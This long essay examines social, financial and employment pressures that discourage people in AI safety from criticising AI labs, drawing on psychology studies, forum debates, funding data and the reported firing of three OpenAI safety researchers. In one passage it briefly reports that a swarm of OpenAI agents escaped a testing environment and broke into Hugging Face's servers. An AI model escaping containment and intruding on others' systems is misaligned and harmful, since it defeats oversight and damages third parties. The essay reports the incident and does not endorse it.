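In the first experiment in Dungan and Epley's *Surprisingly Good Talk* (2024), 114 people recalled a time when someone confronted them for doing something wrong, such as cheating on a partner or eating a roommate's food. Another 114 each read one of these situations and imagined being the confronter, and 38% of them expected the other person to retaliate. Only one of the 114 people who had been confronted reported retaliating. Some may have forgotten retaliating or not admitted it, but the gap is very large to explain by bad memory.

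The researchers then arranged real confrontations between 23 pairs of roommates and 50 romantic couples. Everyone wrote down an unresolved problem with the other person's behaviour and predicted how a conversation about it would go. One randomly chosen member of each pair then raised their problem, and the two talked for about 15 minutes. In both groups the confronters found the other person less angry and more positive than they had expected, and the people they confronted gave similar accounts. Two weeks later, 76 of the 100 romantic partners answered a follow-up survey. On a scale from 1 to 7, their regret averaged 1.29, and 85% chose the lowest score.

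Confronters were also bad at predicting how their particular roommate would react. The correlation between the anger they expected and the anger the roommate reported was about zero, even though the pairs had known each other for two years on average. Romantic partners did only slightly better. Someone who is sure that a friend would never speak to them again after being criticized may therefore be wrong, even if they have known the friend for years.

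Dungan and Epley attribute part of the error to people focusing on the unpleasant thing they have to say and forgetting that the other person will want to repair the relationship. They tested this with 198 people who acted out a dispute between two students over a group project, either live over video or by exchanging recorded messages. Both groups expected similar reactions, but the live conversations went considerably better. If this applies more widely, a long, carefully worded message is a poor substitute for a conversation, although a nervous person would probably prefer to send the message.

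People seem to make the same error when they disagree. Epley (2025) reports that people underestimate how pleasant conversations will be, especially with those who disagree with them, partly because they expect less common ground than they find. Frankness may also have benefits that the model leaves out. In *Selective (dis)honesty*, participants judged people who gave feedback to two others, one of whom coped badly with criticism. They gave the highest trust ratings to someone who was honest with both, rather than to someone who went easy on the sensitive recipient.

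### Telling a friend that their job endangers the world

The problems people raised in Dungan and Epley's live experiments were only moderately serious, with average ratings of 2.7 out of 7 among roommates and 3.3 among couples. A roommate who hears that he leaves dishes in the sink can apologise and wash them, but Ben would have to give up his salary and colleagues, and perhaps accept that he has spent several years making a catastrophe more likely.

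Ben may also not think that he has done anything wrong. The researchers asked people in the first experiment to recall behaviour they already accepted was wrong, but many lab employees believe that their work makes AI safer, or at least no more dangerous than it would otherwise be. In a supplementary experiment, Dungan and Epley told participants whether the two sides agreed about how serious the problem was. When the sides disagreed, both the people imagining confronting someone and those imagining being confronted expected the conversation to go worse. The confronters were still more pessimistic than those being confronted, but both groups were only imagining the conversation.

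The setting helped as well. Roommates and couples had signed up for an open conversation, and the experimenters told them to have it, so nobody had to wonder why their partner was raising a complaint then. For ethical reasons, the couples then had a second conversation about something the confronter appreciated in the other person, which may explain some of the goodwill two weeks later. Ana could also tell Ben what she admires about him, but he would probably notice what she was doing.

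Dungan and Epley expect people to misjudge confrontations between groups less than those between two individuals, because the bonds between groups are weaker. So Ben's reaction may depend on whether he sees Ana as a worried friend or as another representative of the people who think he is evil. Le and Chopik (2025), in *Harnessing the benefits of honesty*, also caution that honesty can damage a relationship when it hurts someone unnecessarily, as when a guest criticises the host's cooking. Ben might find Ana's opinion of his career unnecessarily hurtful, particularly if she has already given it three times.

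The best evidence from inside the community is Lovkush's account of a party where an Anthropic researcher listened calmly while a host condemned capabilities research, but that researcher already thought that AI could cause human extinction. People probably do overestimate how badly a private conversation with a friend like that would go. There is much less reason to think they do so for public criticism. None of these experiments had an audience, and a critical post that names a friend has the disadvantages of a recorded message and also humiliates the friend in front of colleagues.

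### Not forming the criticism at all

The second effect is harder to detect, because a person influenced this way has no secret opinion for an interviewer to uncover. In the model, friendship lowers Ana's estimate of B before she does any arithmetic. She thinks Ben's work is probably fine and never considers whether to confront him.

*When the Ones We Love Misbehave* reports four studies in which participants read about imaginary wrongdoing, recalled real cases, recorded wrongdoing in their daily lives or learned of new immoral behaviour. Participants judged people close to them more leniently than strangers or acquaintances, and had less desire to punish or criticise them. Neuroscience News' *We Are More Forgiving When People Close to Us Misbehave* quotes the researchers' concern that this could lead people to overlook what their friends do or fail to call it out. The researchers hadn't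 tested extremely severe acts, which they thought would put more strain on a relationship.

This seems to contradict Weidman and colleagues, whose participants thought that a friend's crime was as bad as anyone else's. One possible explanation is that burglary leaves little room for interpretation. *Beyond the Pale*, a paper on people who broke quarantine rules, summarises earlier research in which people blamed members of their own group less than outsiders, usually when guilt was uncertain. The harm done by a job at an AI lab is very uncertain, because it depends on what future models will do, whether a competitor would have built them anyway and how much one employee matters. A friend who wants to give Ben the benefit of the doubt can therefore easily do so.

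This kind of leniency could build up without anyone noticing. When a lab publishes a weak safety plan, Ana remembers how hard Ben's team worked on it and assumes there were good reasons for the gaps. A year later she has a generally favourable opinion of the lab and could sincerely give several arguments for it. To show that the friendship caused this, a researcher would need to know what she thought before she met Ben. No one appears to have tracked the views of people in AI safety from before such friendships began.

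### Whether friends bias people more than money does

The economist Bryan Caplan argues in *The Fantasyland of Conflict of Interest* that academic rules on conflicts of interest focus on the wrong thing, because they make researchers disclose who funds them but ignore ideology and friendship, which he thinks corrupt judgement more. People worry about losing a friend over a research finding even if the friend never threatens to end the friendship, and Caplan thinks they may worry even more if the friend makes a point of promising that it won't happen. He adds that even in the sciences, being liked by successful colleagues probably helps your career more than having your own funding.

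Caplan complains that the people who wrote the rules never measured anything, but he offers no measurements for his own claims either. One of his readers replied that rules need clear boundaries, which are much easier to draw around payments than around friendships. That is a fair defence of the existing rules, but it also means they could miss the larger bias because it is harder to record on a form.

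People soon applied the argument to AI safety. One critic of Open Philanthropy cited Caplan to argue that friendships between its leaders and Anthropic's were troubling, on top of any financial connection. The subject came up again when Carlsmith left Open Philanthropy for Anthropic to help design Claude's character. A commenter asked why he felt comfortable accepting equity, when he might one day have to conclude that further training was unsafe and lose a lot of money as a result. Carlsmith agreed that the conflict was real. He planned to accept the equity for the time being, partly because of what he could donate and partly for his own security and freedom. He also planned to keep reconsidering the decision.

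An Anthropic employee who held equity said the equity had almost no influence on their decisions. They thought their social environment, a secure and prestigious job, reluctance to hurt people's feelings and the pleasure of being in the know biased them more. Another participant recalled an argument that having all your friends and colleagues believe something probably distorts your thinking more than equity does. That participant concluded that employees should turn down the equity and have an explicit plan for dealing with the influence of the people around them. They added that AI pessimists need such a plan too.

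The employee has a financial reason to believe their own account. As another commenter pointed out, failing to notice an influence is weak evidence that it isn't there. The same objection applies to what the employee said about social influences, except that people rarely exaggerate a bias that makes them look bad. The remark about pessimists is right. Someone whose friends all regard Anthropic as a menace will find it awkward to praise one of its safety papers, and may start to read those papers less charitably.

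The best measurements come from company boards. In *It Pays to Have Friends* (2009), Byoung-Hyoun Hwang and Seoyoung Kim examined the boards of America's hundred largest companies between 1996 and 2005. By the usual standard, which looks mainly at financial and family ties, 87% of the boards were independent of the chief executive. When Hwang and Kim also counted social ties, such as a shared university, home region or history of military service, only 62% were independent. Those boards paid their chief executives less, linked pay more closely to performance and were quicker to replace them when the company did badly.

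But even if friendship sways directors and evaluators, it may not sway them more than money would. Caplan's stronger claim remains a plausible guess until someone compares the two influences on the same kind of judgement in AI safety.

### What a friend knows

Dismissing every favorable opinion of a friend as biased would discard useful evidence. Someone who has known a lab researcher for ten years may have seen her admit mistakes, turn down money or argue with her managers about safety. A stranger has to guess at these things from her employer's press releases.

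Suppose, again with invented numbers, that half of all lab researchers would resign over a serious safety failure. Ana knows that Ben once quit a well-paid job on principle. Suppose also that researchers who would resign are four times as likely to have done something like that as those who wouldn't. Ana should then put the chance that Ben would resign at 80%, while a stranger who knows nothing about him should put it at 50%. Ana trusts Ben more because she has better evidence, and she would be wrong to ignore it to look impartial.

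But friends may know less about each other's characters than they think. Le and Chopik cite research that found little agreement among friends about who is honest, and the roommates in Dungan and Epley's experiment couldn't predict each other's anger. Ana also gets a one-sided account from Ben. She hears the company's reasoning over dinner from somebody she likes, and some of what reassures her may be confidential, so nobody else can check it.

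Ben's character also helps Ana answer only some of the questions that matter. His honesty is relevant to whether he would hide a bad test result, or whether he took the job for the reasons he gives. But it is almost no evidence of whether his lab can control the model it is training, because honest and kind people can be wrong about that together. If Ana is less worried about Anthropic's next model because Ben is a good person, she could ask whether she would accept the same reassurance about OpenAI from an equally good person she had never met.

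Critics with no friends at the labs avoid this problem but have less information. Elmore's decision not to befriend lab employees protects her from going easy on them, but it also means she would be among the last to hear if one of them had a good reason for staying.

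## How jobs, grants and access discourage criticism

When Ana was deciding whether to tell Ben to leave his lab, she valued the possible harm to her career at only $100. Many people in AI safety would have to put the figure much higher. Some hope to work at a lab, some live on grants from people with ties to one, and some study models they can use only with a lab's permission. Staying friends with Ben wouldn't protect Ana from these losses, because the people who hand out jobs and grants may never have met either of them.

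### Jobs at the labs

In 2024 a LessWrong user argued that criticism of the labs was a public good that nobody had much incentive to supply. Many people entering AI safety hoped to work at a lab for the salary, the prestige and the chance to influence the technology directly. They believed, correctly in this user's view, that a reputation for criticising labs would keep them from being hired. As a result, only people who had already given up on working at a lab criticised the labs strongly.

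Criticising one lab does not always stop a researcher from being hired by another. Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI in May 2024 and said publicly that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products", as Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* reported. Anthropic hired him soon afterwards. But Leike was already famous in the field, and a lab may not mind hearing its rival criticised. A junior researcher who thinks nobody should be training these models has a harder problem, because saying so means criticising every lab that might employ them.

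The financial stakes have also grown since then. Anthropic first sold shares to the public on 19 November 2026, and its 5,300 employees hold an estimated $232 billion in equity, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). Even if that total includes the seven founders, who have more than $20 billion each, the other employees would average over $10 million. Early staff probably own most of it, and new hires are unlikely to do as well, but few nonprofit researchers would be indifferent to those figures.

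The LessWrong user found it easier to evaluate the labs after spending more time in London and Washington, where fewer people had close ties to them, but acknowledged that moving in the opposite direction might have felt just as enlightening. Someone who ran a website scoring the labs on safety replied that senior people in the field had been overwhelmingly positive about the site. The LessWrong user suspected that this was partly because the scores didn't really threaten the labs, and partly because criticising labs had become less taboo over the previous year.

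Open criticism has become even less taboo. Nolan (2026) reports in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* that prominent safety figures broke openly with the company in the run-up to the share sale. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, told Nolan that many researchers he knows think Anthropic is the company most likely to get everyone killed. Adler had already left the labs and co-founded an organisation that sets safety benchmarks for them, so he fits the theory that strong critics are people who no longer want a job at a lab.

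This fits current employees less well. The blogger Zvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* quotes a post by Jasmine Wang, then at OpenAI, about a petition asking the US government to pace AI development. The petition had 1,386 signatories, and she guessed they made up 8–10% of all staff at the leading labs. But signing a petition about the whole industry with more than a thousand others is much safer than criticising your own employer by name.

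### Grants from Open Philanthropy

Ozzie Gooen's impression is that funders make people in effective altruism more nervous than anyone else does. A 2024 LessWrong thread gives this some support. It began with a post accusing Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) of being untrustworthy on AI safety. The writer almost didn't write it, then stayed off the site for three days for fear that people would be angry. They had thought there was some chance that many others agreed but were too afraid to say so.

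Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, gave the most detailed reply. He said that Open Philanthropy avoided groups that might embarrass it or its main donor, Dustin Moskovitz. By his account, it would never tell a group to keep quiet, because that would look terrible if it came out, but a group that didn't take the hint would get less and less money.

Habryka's account was milder about the labs themselves. He thought the funder no longer minded criticism of OpenAI, because its relationship with the company had collapsed after OpenAI's board briefly fired Sam Altman in 2023. He called criticising Anthropic "slightly risky". He thought a grantee could safely mix praise with criticism, but that the funder would consider it bad judgement to tell the company that it was harming the world or ought to stop. He added that the funder used to be much worse about this. In his view, grantees were much more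 likely to lose funding over work associated with the political right.

Another commenter, who was more relaxed than Habryka about playing politics, described pressure to "stay in line". People around Open Philanthropy expected one another to check in before saying or doing anything, and they criticised action much more readily than inaction. The commenter had seen the funder try to block or restrain several efforts to explain the risks of AI plainly to policymakers. The funder would probably say that the people involved were too inexperienced, and the commenter accepted that this could be a real problem. The commenter also thought the blocking had eased over time, and credited the funder with building much of the field.

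Habryka had reasons to know about these things, and also reasons to be annoyed. He said his organisation, Lightcone, could no longer get money from Open Philanthropy. When someone asked him for examples of right-leaning projects that Open Philanthropy had turned down, he didn't want to reveal what he had heard in private. That was decent of him, but it left readers with little they could check.

Later that year, a member of the funder's AI governance team responded to what they called misconceptions. They wrote that the leading AI companies were creating enormous risks with inadequate precautions, and that people should criticise specific reckless behaviour. Several grantees already did so regularly, but the team member thought such criticism was too rare. They also said that most guesses about why the funder had rejected a project were wrong, and that it had funded hundreds of people who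 disagreed with it about something fundamental.

As evidence, the team member posted examples of staff and grantees criticising AI companies. Habryka pointed out that some came from journalists at Future Perfect, a section of Vox that the funder had never supported, and the team member apologised. Habryka also objected that Open Philanthropy mostly recommended grants and that the money came from Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. He guessed that Good Ventures was less tolerant of criticism, at least of itself.

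Both accounts could be true. A funder can sincerely want more criticism of reckless behaviour and still doubt the judgement of someone who tells Anthropic to shut down. Its grantees, who seldom learn why an application failed, may avoid both kinds of criticism to be safe. The reply is good evidence that the funder had no general rule against criticising labs, but we can't tell from it how many grantees had softened a report as a precaution.

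Turning down the biggest funder can hurt other groups too. Habryka said that METR and the Alignment Research Center, from which it grew, had mostly avoided Open Philanthropy's money because of conflicts of interest. He said they had therefore taken a very large share of other donors' money, which left everyone else more dependent on Open Philanthropy.

Coefficient Giving has changed in some ways since then. It is on course to give away $2 billion this year across all its causes, according to *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026). Its chief executive, Alexander Berger, told Smith that it is "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation" and that companies shouldn't be left to regulate themselves. Moskovitz and Tuna moved their stake in Anthropic to a nonprofit in 2025 so they would not profit personally, according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO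 raises hopes for a charitable windfall*.

The dependence remains, however. Redwood Research, a nonprofit that helped OpenAI investigate a serious security incident this year, received $36 million from Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* notes that Coefficient has admitted to holding a concentrated share of AI safety philanthropy and has asked other donors to correct its blind spots. Transformer discloses that Coefficient is its main funder. Holly Elmore of PauseAI US has publicly accused Coefficient of refusing to fund her group because it serves Anthropic's interests. She may be right, but a funder that thought protests were ineffective would have made the same decision.

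### Anthropic employees as donors

The other donors may turn out to be Anthropic's staff. The founders' pledge to give away 80% of their equity is worth $112 billion at the price of the share sale. KSL reports that the company also matches employees' gifts of equity with its own shares, though many employees can't sell or donate most of their holdings until next spring.

If the founders gave away 10% of that $112 billion each year, and only 5% of those gifts went to AI safety, the field would receive $560 million a year from them. A participant in the 2024 thread put spending on the entire field at about $400 million. The percentages are invented and the share price may collapse, but the founders could become the largest donors to AI safety without being especially interested in it.

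Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy recommends that AI companies have independent bodies review their safety claims, and requires that those bodies have no financial interest in Anthropic. But Holden Karnofsky, who led the policy's latest revision, wrote on LessWrong that many of the company's employees are socially part of the AI safety community, and could be major donors to the nonprofits that might do the reviewing.

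In early 2026, an EA Forum writer worried that donations from people at Anthropic would influence the groups that are supposed to scrutinise the company. Effective altruists had decided that AI safety was a top priority, so some of them joined Anthropic and became rich. The writer argued that they will now tend to fund groups whose work is compatible with the company carrying on. Groups that want Anthropic to slow down or stop will get less, even if nobody at the company threatens a critic. The writer compared this to drug companies influencing the content of doctors' training by funding it, which can happen even when nobody involved is lying.

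In reply to the obvious objection that this is just a community paying for what it believes in, the writer argued that a group loses its independence once it could no longer afford to publish a finding that threatens its donors, even if it has no such finding now. By that standard almost any large donor is a problem, including Coefficient Giving, so a group's independence depends largely on how many other donors it could turn to.

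The writer thought that although some of the thousands of employees are critical of their employer, and a few might even support groups like PauseAI, they would tend to give in similar ways without anyone organising it, because they share colleagues, advisers, sources of information and a stake in the company's success. A commenter added that Anthropic's hiring also favours people who believe in its approach. The writer agreed that two further objections were serious, namely that governments and foundations outside EA are spending more on AI safety, and that funders may already have safeguards the writer didn't know about.

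To make the argument testable, the writer predicted that within five years money from Anthropic shares would make up more than 40% of funding for AI safety nonprofits. Other predictions were that groups recommending binding limits on AI companies would grow more slowly than average, and that METR would grow more slowly than evaluators closer to Anthropic. The writer would admit to being wrong if most of the money came from outside the industry and the groups' findings led to binding constraints on Anthropic. The funding prediction seems plausible, given the sums involved. Slow growth among groups that recommend binding limits would be harder to interpret, because donors might sincerely think that campaigns for such limits don't work.

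Some groups have prepared for this better than others. METR told Transformer that it takes no money from AI companies, their executives or people it works with directly on major risk decisions, and that it is usually stricter in practice. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, accepts money from large labs. The Center for AI Safety, FAR AI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) had no published policy on donations from lab employees. They may still refuse such donations, and MIRI has been one of the labs' harshest critics for years.

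The Next Web points out that the budget for checking AI companies increasingly depends on what those companies' shares are worth. Even without interference from donors, a nonprofit that expects gifts of Anthropic stock would lose money if it published something that made the price fall. One report would rarely move the price much, but the nonprofit's staff would have a financial reason to hope that Anthropic does well, as the company's own employees do.

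### Investors

Jaan Tallinn, one of Anthropic's first investors, discussed this problem with a critic on LessWrong. He said his rough policy is to invest in AI companies and spend the proceeds on AI safety. He argued that prominent founders can easily raise money elsewhere, that he can give away more when he is richer, and that his giving matters most if AI advances quickly, which is also when his shares would do best.

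The critic answered that people could reasonably take an investment as an endorsement, and that investing in a company like Anthropic could make it socially harder to speak out about it later. Tallinn agreed. The risk of seeming to approve had made him hesitate, and he had discussed it with Eliezer Yudkowsky before investing. But a world in which he had declined to invest didn't seem obviously better to him. He didn't say whether the investment had ever made him hold anything back.

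Wei Dai, a longtime LessWrong contributor, declined a chance to invest in Anthropic, mainly because he didn't want to signal approval of its plans or get personally involved in work that he thought made a catastrophe more likely. He also worried that owning shares would bias "my thoughts and speech" in the company's favour.

Dai gave up a lot of money to protect his judgement, which few people would do. But if Tallinn is right that the founders could have raised the same amount elsewhere, Dai's refusal to invest didn't slow Anthropic down and left him with less to spend on safety. As a compromise, the critic suggested that investors publish their concerns about a company before investing. Future employees would then know what to look out for, and investors would find it harder to forget those concerns later.

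### Access, colleagues and organisations

Outside researchers can study some risks only with a lab's permission. *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal report from October 2026 republished by Hindustan Times, describes a deal that gives METR staff "employee-like access" to Anthropic's offices, hardware and internal systems. Anthropic told its employees to share information with METR, except in a few categories such as model design. OpenAI ran a pilot in which people from METR and Redwood assessed its safety systems from the inside. METR said OpenAI had redacted some of the findings that METR could share.

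These arrangements are voluntary, so an evaluator that annoys a lab could lose its access. There is little sign so far that this has made METR timid. In July 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents escaped from a testing environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI brought in METR to investigate, and METR's detailed report, published in late August, revealed the scale of the incident. But readers can't see what an evaluator chose to leave out, and a young organisation with access to only one lab might be more cautious than METR.

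Criticising a lab can also harm people other than the critic. The person who ran the site scoring the labs thought that people often avoid public criticism because they worry about how it would affect their organisation or people associated with them. Suppose a junior researcher at an evaluator wants to call a lab reckless on social media while her director is negotiating for access to its next model. If her post made the talks fail, her colleagues would lose months of work. She might be willing to risk her own career to speak honestly, but keeping quiet to protect her colleagues would feel considerate rather than cowardly.

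The LessWrong user who wrote about jobs also thought that groups that criticised the labs or went straight to policymakers acquired labels in EA circles such as "not serious" and "untrustworthy". The user accepted that people often had genuine doubts about these groups, but suspected that they exaggerated those doubts when a group was openly critical. The site's owner replied that most of the complaints about Conjecture, an AI company whose staff campaign on AI risk, were fair. To settle the matter, somebody would have to find equally irritating groups that praised the labs and see how the same people treated them.

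### What an employer can do

An employer can forbid criticism in a contract and fire the critic, while friends and funders can make criticism unpleasant or expensive. In 2024 Vox revealed that OpenAI had asked departing staff to promise never to disparage the company or mention the promise. Those who refused could lose equity they had already earned. OpenAI then dropped the terms and told former employees that it wouldn't enforce them.

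Daniel Kokotajlo, who spoke about struggling for courage at OpenAI, had left that April and was prepared to give up his equity to be free to criticise the company. According to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI researcher believes company is "fairly close" to AGI*, he later described a "chilling effect" on staff who tried to publish research on the risks of very advanced AI. He said the company's communications and lobbying teams had a growing say in what it considered appropriate to publish. An employee in that position could be unable to publish the research even with the support of a group of friends who all agreed with them.

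### The firing of three OpenAI researchers

On 1 October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been its main technical contact with METR during the Hugging Face investigation. Korbak and Balesni also led an influential paper on monitoring the reasoning that models write out before they answer, which can reveal misbehavior.

According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*, OpenAI suspected a leak after a September article about Astra, a new OpenAI model whose design made its reasoning harder to follow. OpenAI's security staff asked three safety researchers to unlock their personal phones, and found that some of them had set their messages to an outside safety researcher to disappear. About a week later, OpenAI called the three into separate 2 p.m. meetings and fired them.

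OpenAI said that the three researchers had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. After they published an open letter, OpenAI said it had found a "significant breach of trust" beyond what the letter described. In its statement, printed in full in the Financial Express article *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, the company denied ever dismissing anyone for raising concerns. It also promised to keep working with outside assessors.

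The researchers deny leaking anything. Korbak said OpenAI told him verbally that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, but did not specify what he had said or when. He replied that talking to METR was his job. Balesni said the company accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). In their letter, the researchers said he had taken care to remove sensitive details from what he shared. All three had raised concerns inside OpenAI about designs that would make models harder to monitor, and Korbak believes this was the real reason for the firings.

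OpenAI has not said publicly what information it thinks the three people it dismissed shared, or what the further breach of trust was. Wiblin thought the reasons they were given looked like pretexts, because the reasons were weak and differed from person to person even though the meetings were simultaneous. The lack of a written explanation looks bad. The simultaneous meetings are weaker evidence, since a company that had uncovered a leak by three people would probably also dismiss them together.

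Some evidence favours OpenAI. The three had been openly critical for some time without losing their jobs. Balesni had posted that he worked at OpenAI and thought AI was more than 10% likely to kill all humans. Korbak had written that he was unhappy with much of what the company did, and very happy that he was allowed to say so. And any company would investigate if it thought someone had leaked the design of its newest product. Balesni said that part of him hoped it was only a badly run investigation, made worse by paranoia and lack of sleep.

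The firings could discourage criticism whichever account is true. If OpenAI had explained exactly which rule the three broke, their former colleagues could avoid breaking it and keep talking to METR. Without that explanation, employees are safest saying as little as possible to anyone outside. Wang wrote on X that she worried employees would be too afraid to tell auditors what was really going on, according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*. Korbak feared that OpenAI would use the firings as an excuse to pull back from METR.

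OpenAI had already fired another safety researcher, Leopold Aschenbrenner, in April 2024 over an alleged leak. He said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers. No one has published a count of employees who have since stopped talking to outsiders, and the people warning of a chilling effect include those with the most reason to be angry.

Employees are less vulnerable when they criticize their employer together than when they do it alone. Wiblin argues that companies respond to criticism partly because they fear their staff will see them as the bad guys and leave. OpenAI can replace three safety researchers fairly easily, but it would struggle to replace several hundred engineers. But each engineer has to decide whether to speak before knowing how many others will.

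### How often doctors report a colleague

Researchers have measured how often doctors stay silent about unfit colleagues. In *Physicians' Perceptions, Preparedness for Reporting, and Experiences Related to Impaired and Incompetent Colleagues*, Catherine DesRoches and colleagues (2010) surveyed American doctors in seven specialties and received 1,891 replies, a response rate of 64%. Of these doctors, 309 (17%) had direct personal knowledge of a colleague who was impaired, for instance by alcohol, or otherwise incompetent to practise. Two thirds of the 309 had reported the colleague to the relevant authority.

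The most common reason for doing nothing, given by 58 doctors, was that they believed someone else was dealing with the problem. Another 46 thought nothing would happen if they reported it, and 36 feared retribution. Fear may have been more common than these answers suggest, since doctors would probably rather say that they trusted a colleague to act than that they were scared.

A third of the doctors who knew about a dangerous colleague didn't report them, even though doctors are told to report and have somewhere to do it. Only 64% of those surveyed completely agreed that doctors should report every such case. In AI safety, the rules are weaker and the cases are much less clear-cut. Few people would defend a surgeon who operates drunk, but many thoughtful people think that working at Anthropic is one of the best things a person can do. So the proportion of people in AI safety who keep their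 concerns to themselves could well be higher than a third, though some of those concerns would be about things that aren't wrong. A researcher who is worried about a lab can also easily assume that METR is already looking into it, just as the 58 doctors assumed that someone else was dealing with their colleague.

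## How private doubts stay private, and what brings them into the open

People who keep a concern to themselves may also be wrong about what everyone else thinks. In pluralistic ignorance, most members of a group privately doubt something but wrongly believe that the others accept it. Each takes the others' silence for agreement and keeps quiet too, which gives everyone else another reason to think they are alone in their doubt.

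### Students who thought everyone else was comfortable

The best-known demonstration concerns drinking at Princeton University. In *Pluralistic Ignorance and Alcohol Use on Campus* (1993), Deborah Prentice and Dale Miller asked 132 students how comfortable they were with campus drinking habits and how comfortable they thought the average student was, both on a scale from 1 to 11. The students rated their own comfort at 5.3 on average and the average student's at 7.0. If they had judged one another correctly, the two figures would have been about the same.

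In a second study, students thought even their friends were more comfortable than they were. Lab employees, too, may not know when their friends at work have doubts.

Prentice and Miller then followed a group of students through a semester. The men's attitudes to drinking moved towards what they wrongly believed to be the norm, while the women's did not. A man who started the term uneasy about the drinking, and thought he was the only one, might have been less uneasy by the end. In a fourth study, students who thought they differed from the others also felt more alienated from the university, even though the difference was imaginary.

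Part of the gap may come from students wanting to look more responsible than their peers. But correcting the mistake seems to change behaviour. In *Exposing Pluralistic Ignorance to Reduce Alcohol Use Among College Students* (1998), Christine Schroeder and Prentice had some first-year students discuss how they misjudged one another. Months later, those students reported drinking less than others who had discussed how to make responsible decisions as individuals.

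Nobody seems to have published answers to the same pair of questions from staff at an AI lab. Without those answers, an outsider can't tell whether a lab is full of people who wrongly think they are alone in their doubts or whether most of its staff are happy with the work.

### Pressure that nobody applies

Pluralistic ignorance can only silence people who already have doubts. In 2026 a LessWrong contributor described passive social pressure, which could stop doubts from arising. It is the influence of what the people around you treat as reasonable, when nobody is asking you to conform. You can notice active social pressure and push back, because it comes from somebody who wants you to conform.

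The contributor had been arguing with some Anthropic employees. Others were comparing the company's progress with *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario in which AI companies race to build superhuman AI, with human extinction as one possible ending. The contributor asked the employees to promise not to treat the scenario's timetable as a target. They reacted as if accused of cowardice and listed reasons not to worry. This worried the contributor more, because people who think only the weak-willed give in to pressure are unlikely to check whether it is affecting them.

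The contributor's main example was Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. The contributor thinks it held so steadily because the industry treated it as a schedule. Many chip designers would have said they worked just as hard when they were ahead of schedule as when they were behind, but the contributor thinks they would have been wrong. Another example was the election forecaster Nate Silver, whose work supposedly got worse within months of a like-minded colleague leaving for CNN.

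These examples are suggestive at best. Chipmakers had commercial reasons to keep to a common schedule, and the decline in Silver's work is the contributor's impression. The Anthropic staff probably could not have said anything to reassure someone who took their reasons for confidence as a bad sign. One commenter objected that the labs had worked as hard as they could even during the months when they believed they were behind the scenario's schedule. The contributor found this somewhat reassuring.

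The advice at the end is sensible whether or not the examples hold up. People should write down what they believe and why, so they can check later whether their views have drifted, and find at least one close friend who will argue with them. For someone at a lab, a friend who works elsewhere would probably be more useful.

### Two people who left Anthropic

Ivan Vendrov took a junior job at Anthropic in late 2022, when about forty people worked in its office. In *Some Memories of Early Anthropic*, Vendrov (2026) recalls having doubts within weeks. The company was pursuing dull commercial uses, such as automating customer support, to pay for bigger models, and he couldn't see how its alignment research would work for much more powerful systems. But he thought his colleagues were brilliant, he found the leadership "very responsive to criticism", and he knew he tended to be too fond of his own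 grand theories, so he swallowed his doubts.

Nobody had told him to. In December a friend told him he was obviously unhappy at Anthropic. He agreed, but he couldn't win any of the arguments about it, and decided he needed to work harder and find stronger evidence. Settling disagreements by argument is probably better than settling them by rank, but it is hard on a new employee who has only a vague misgiving. He may also have lost the arguments because he was wrong.

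Other people disagreed openly about smaller things. When somebody said at lunch that they were all there because they worried about extinction, Vendrov's teammate replied that some of them just thought the technology was cool. After an awkward pause, the conversation moved on. After the company surprised its staff with a sushi chef one evening, a co-founder complained on Slack that it set the wrong tone.

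One of Vendrov's worst fears was that the labs were building a billion "traumatized bureaucrats". At 2 a.m. he messaged a stranger on Twitter who had raised a similar concern, which led to an odd call with the stranger's friend. Vendrov thought about reporting the call to Anthropic's security team, but couldn't remember having shared anything confidential.

Vendrov resigned from Anthropic in April 2023. NDTV's *Why An Anthropic Employee Quit After Just Eight Months* reports that he wrote in his journal that he did not feel safe at the company, and that he had been too preoccupied to think about the equity he gave up by leaving early. In *Anthropic are the Good Guys*, Vendrov (2026) blames a "fear-greed complex" for paralysing him there, although greed is a little hard to reconcile with not thinking about his equity. He also thinks that people at Anthropic want to be seen as good by one another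 and by thinkers they admire. A colleague who suggests that the work may be harmful threatens that image.

Vendrov reconstructed these scenes from memory more than three years later and chose emotionally intense ones. He warns that they don't describe Anthropic as a whole, and the company is now far larger.

Shaya Zarkesh worked there much more recently. He joined in October 2024, rose to lead a research infrastructure team and left about three months before publishing an open letter, dated 26 November 2026 and updated on 1 December. In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, Zarkesh (2026) explains that he resigned partly because he was no longer confident that the world was better off with Anthropic in it. Only after leaving did he recognise how much he had been reasoning towards the conclusion he wanted. Over the next three months he had hundreds of conversations with people in AI safety,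 the media and other labs, and some of the doubts that had led him to resign grew stronger.

His explanation starts from Anthropic's case for building the most advanced models, which is largely that it doesn't trust anyone else to lead the race. The more charitably its staff think of OpenAI, the harder it is for them to defend their own work. People whose identities depend on doing good therefore have a reason to keep thinking badly of their competitors, and a bias is especially hard to spot when intelligent, well-meaning colleagues share it. EconoTimes' *Former Anthropic Researcher Says AI Safety May Require Trust Among Rival Labs* (2026) quotes him as calling his earlier attitude to Sam Altman "far too cynical".

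People can notice that their colleagues all think alike without knowing which of their shared beliefs is wrong. According to IT之家's *Anthropic 离职研究员：阿莫迪和奥尔特曼不妨坐下来好好谈谈*, Zarkesh used to describe the company's culture as a "hive mind" while he worked there, but didn't realise that its distrust might be turning important potential partners into enemies.

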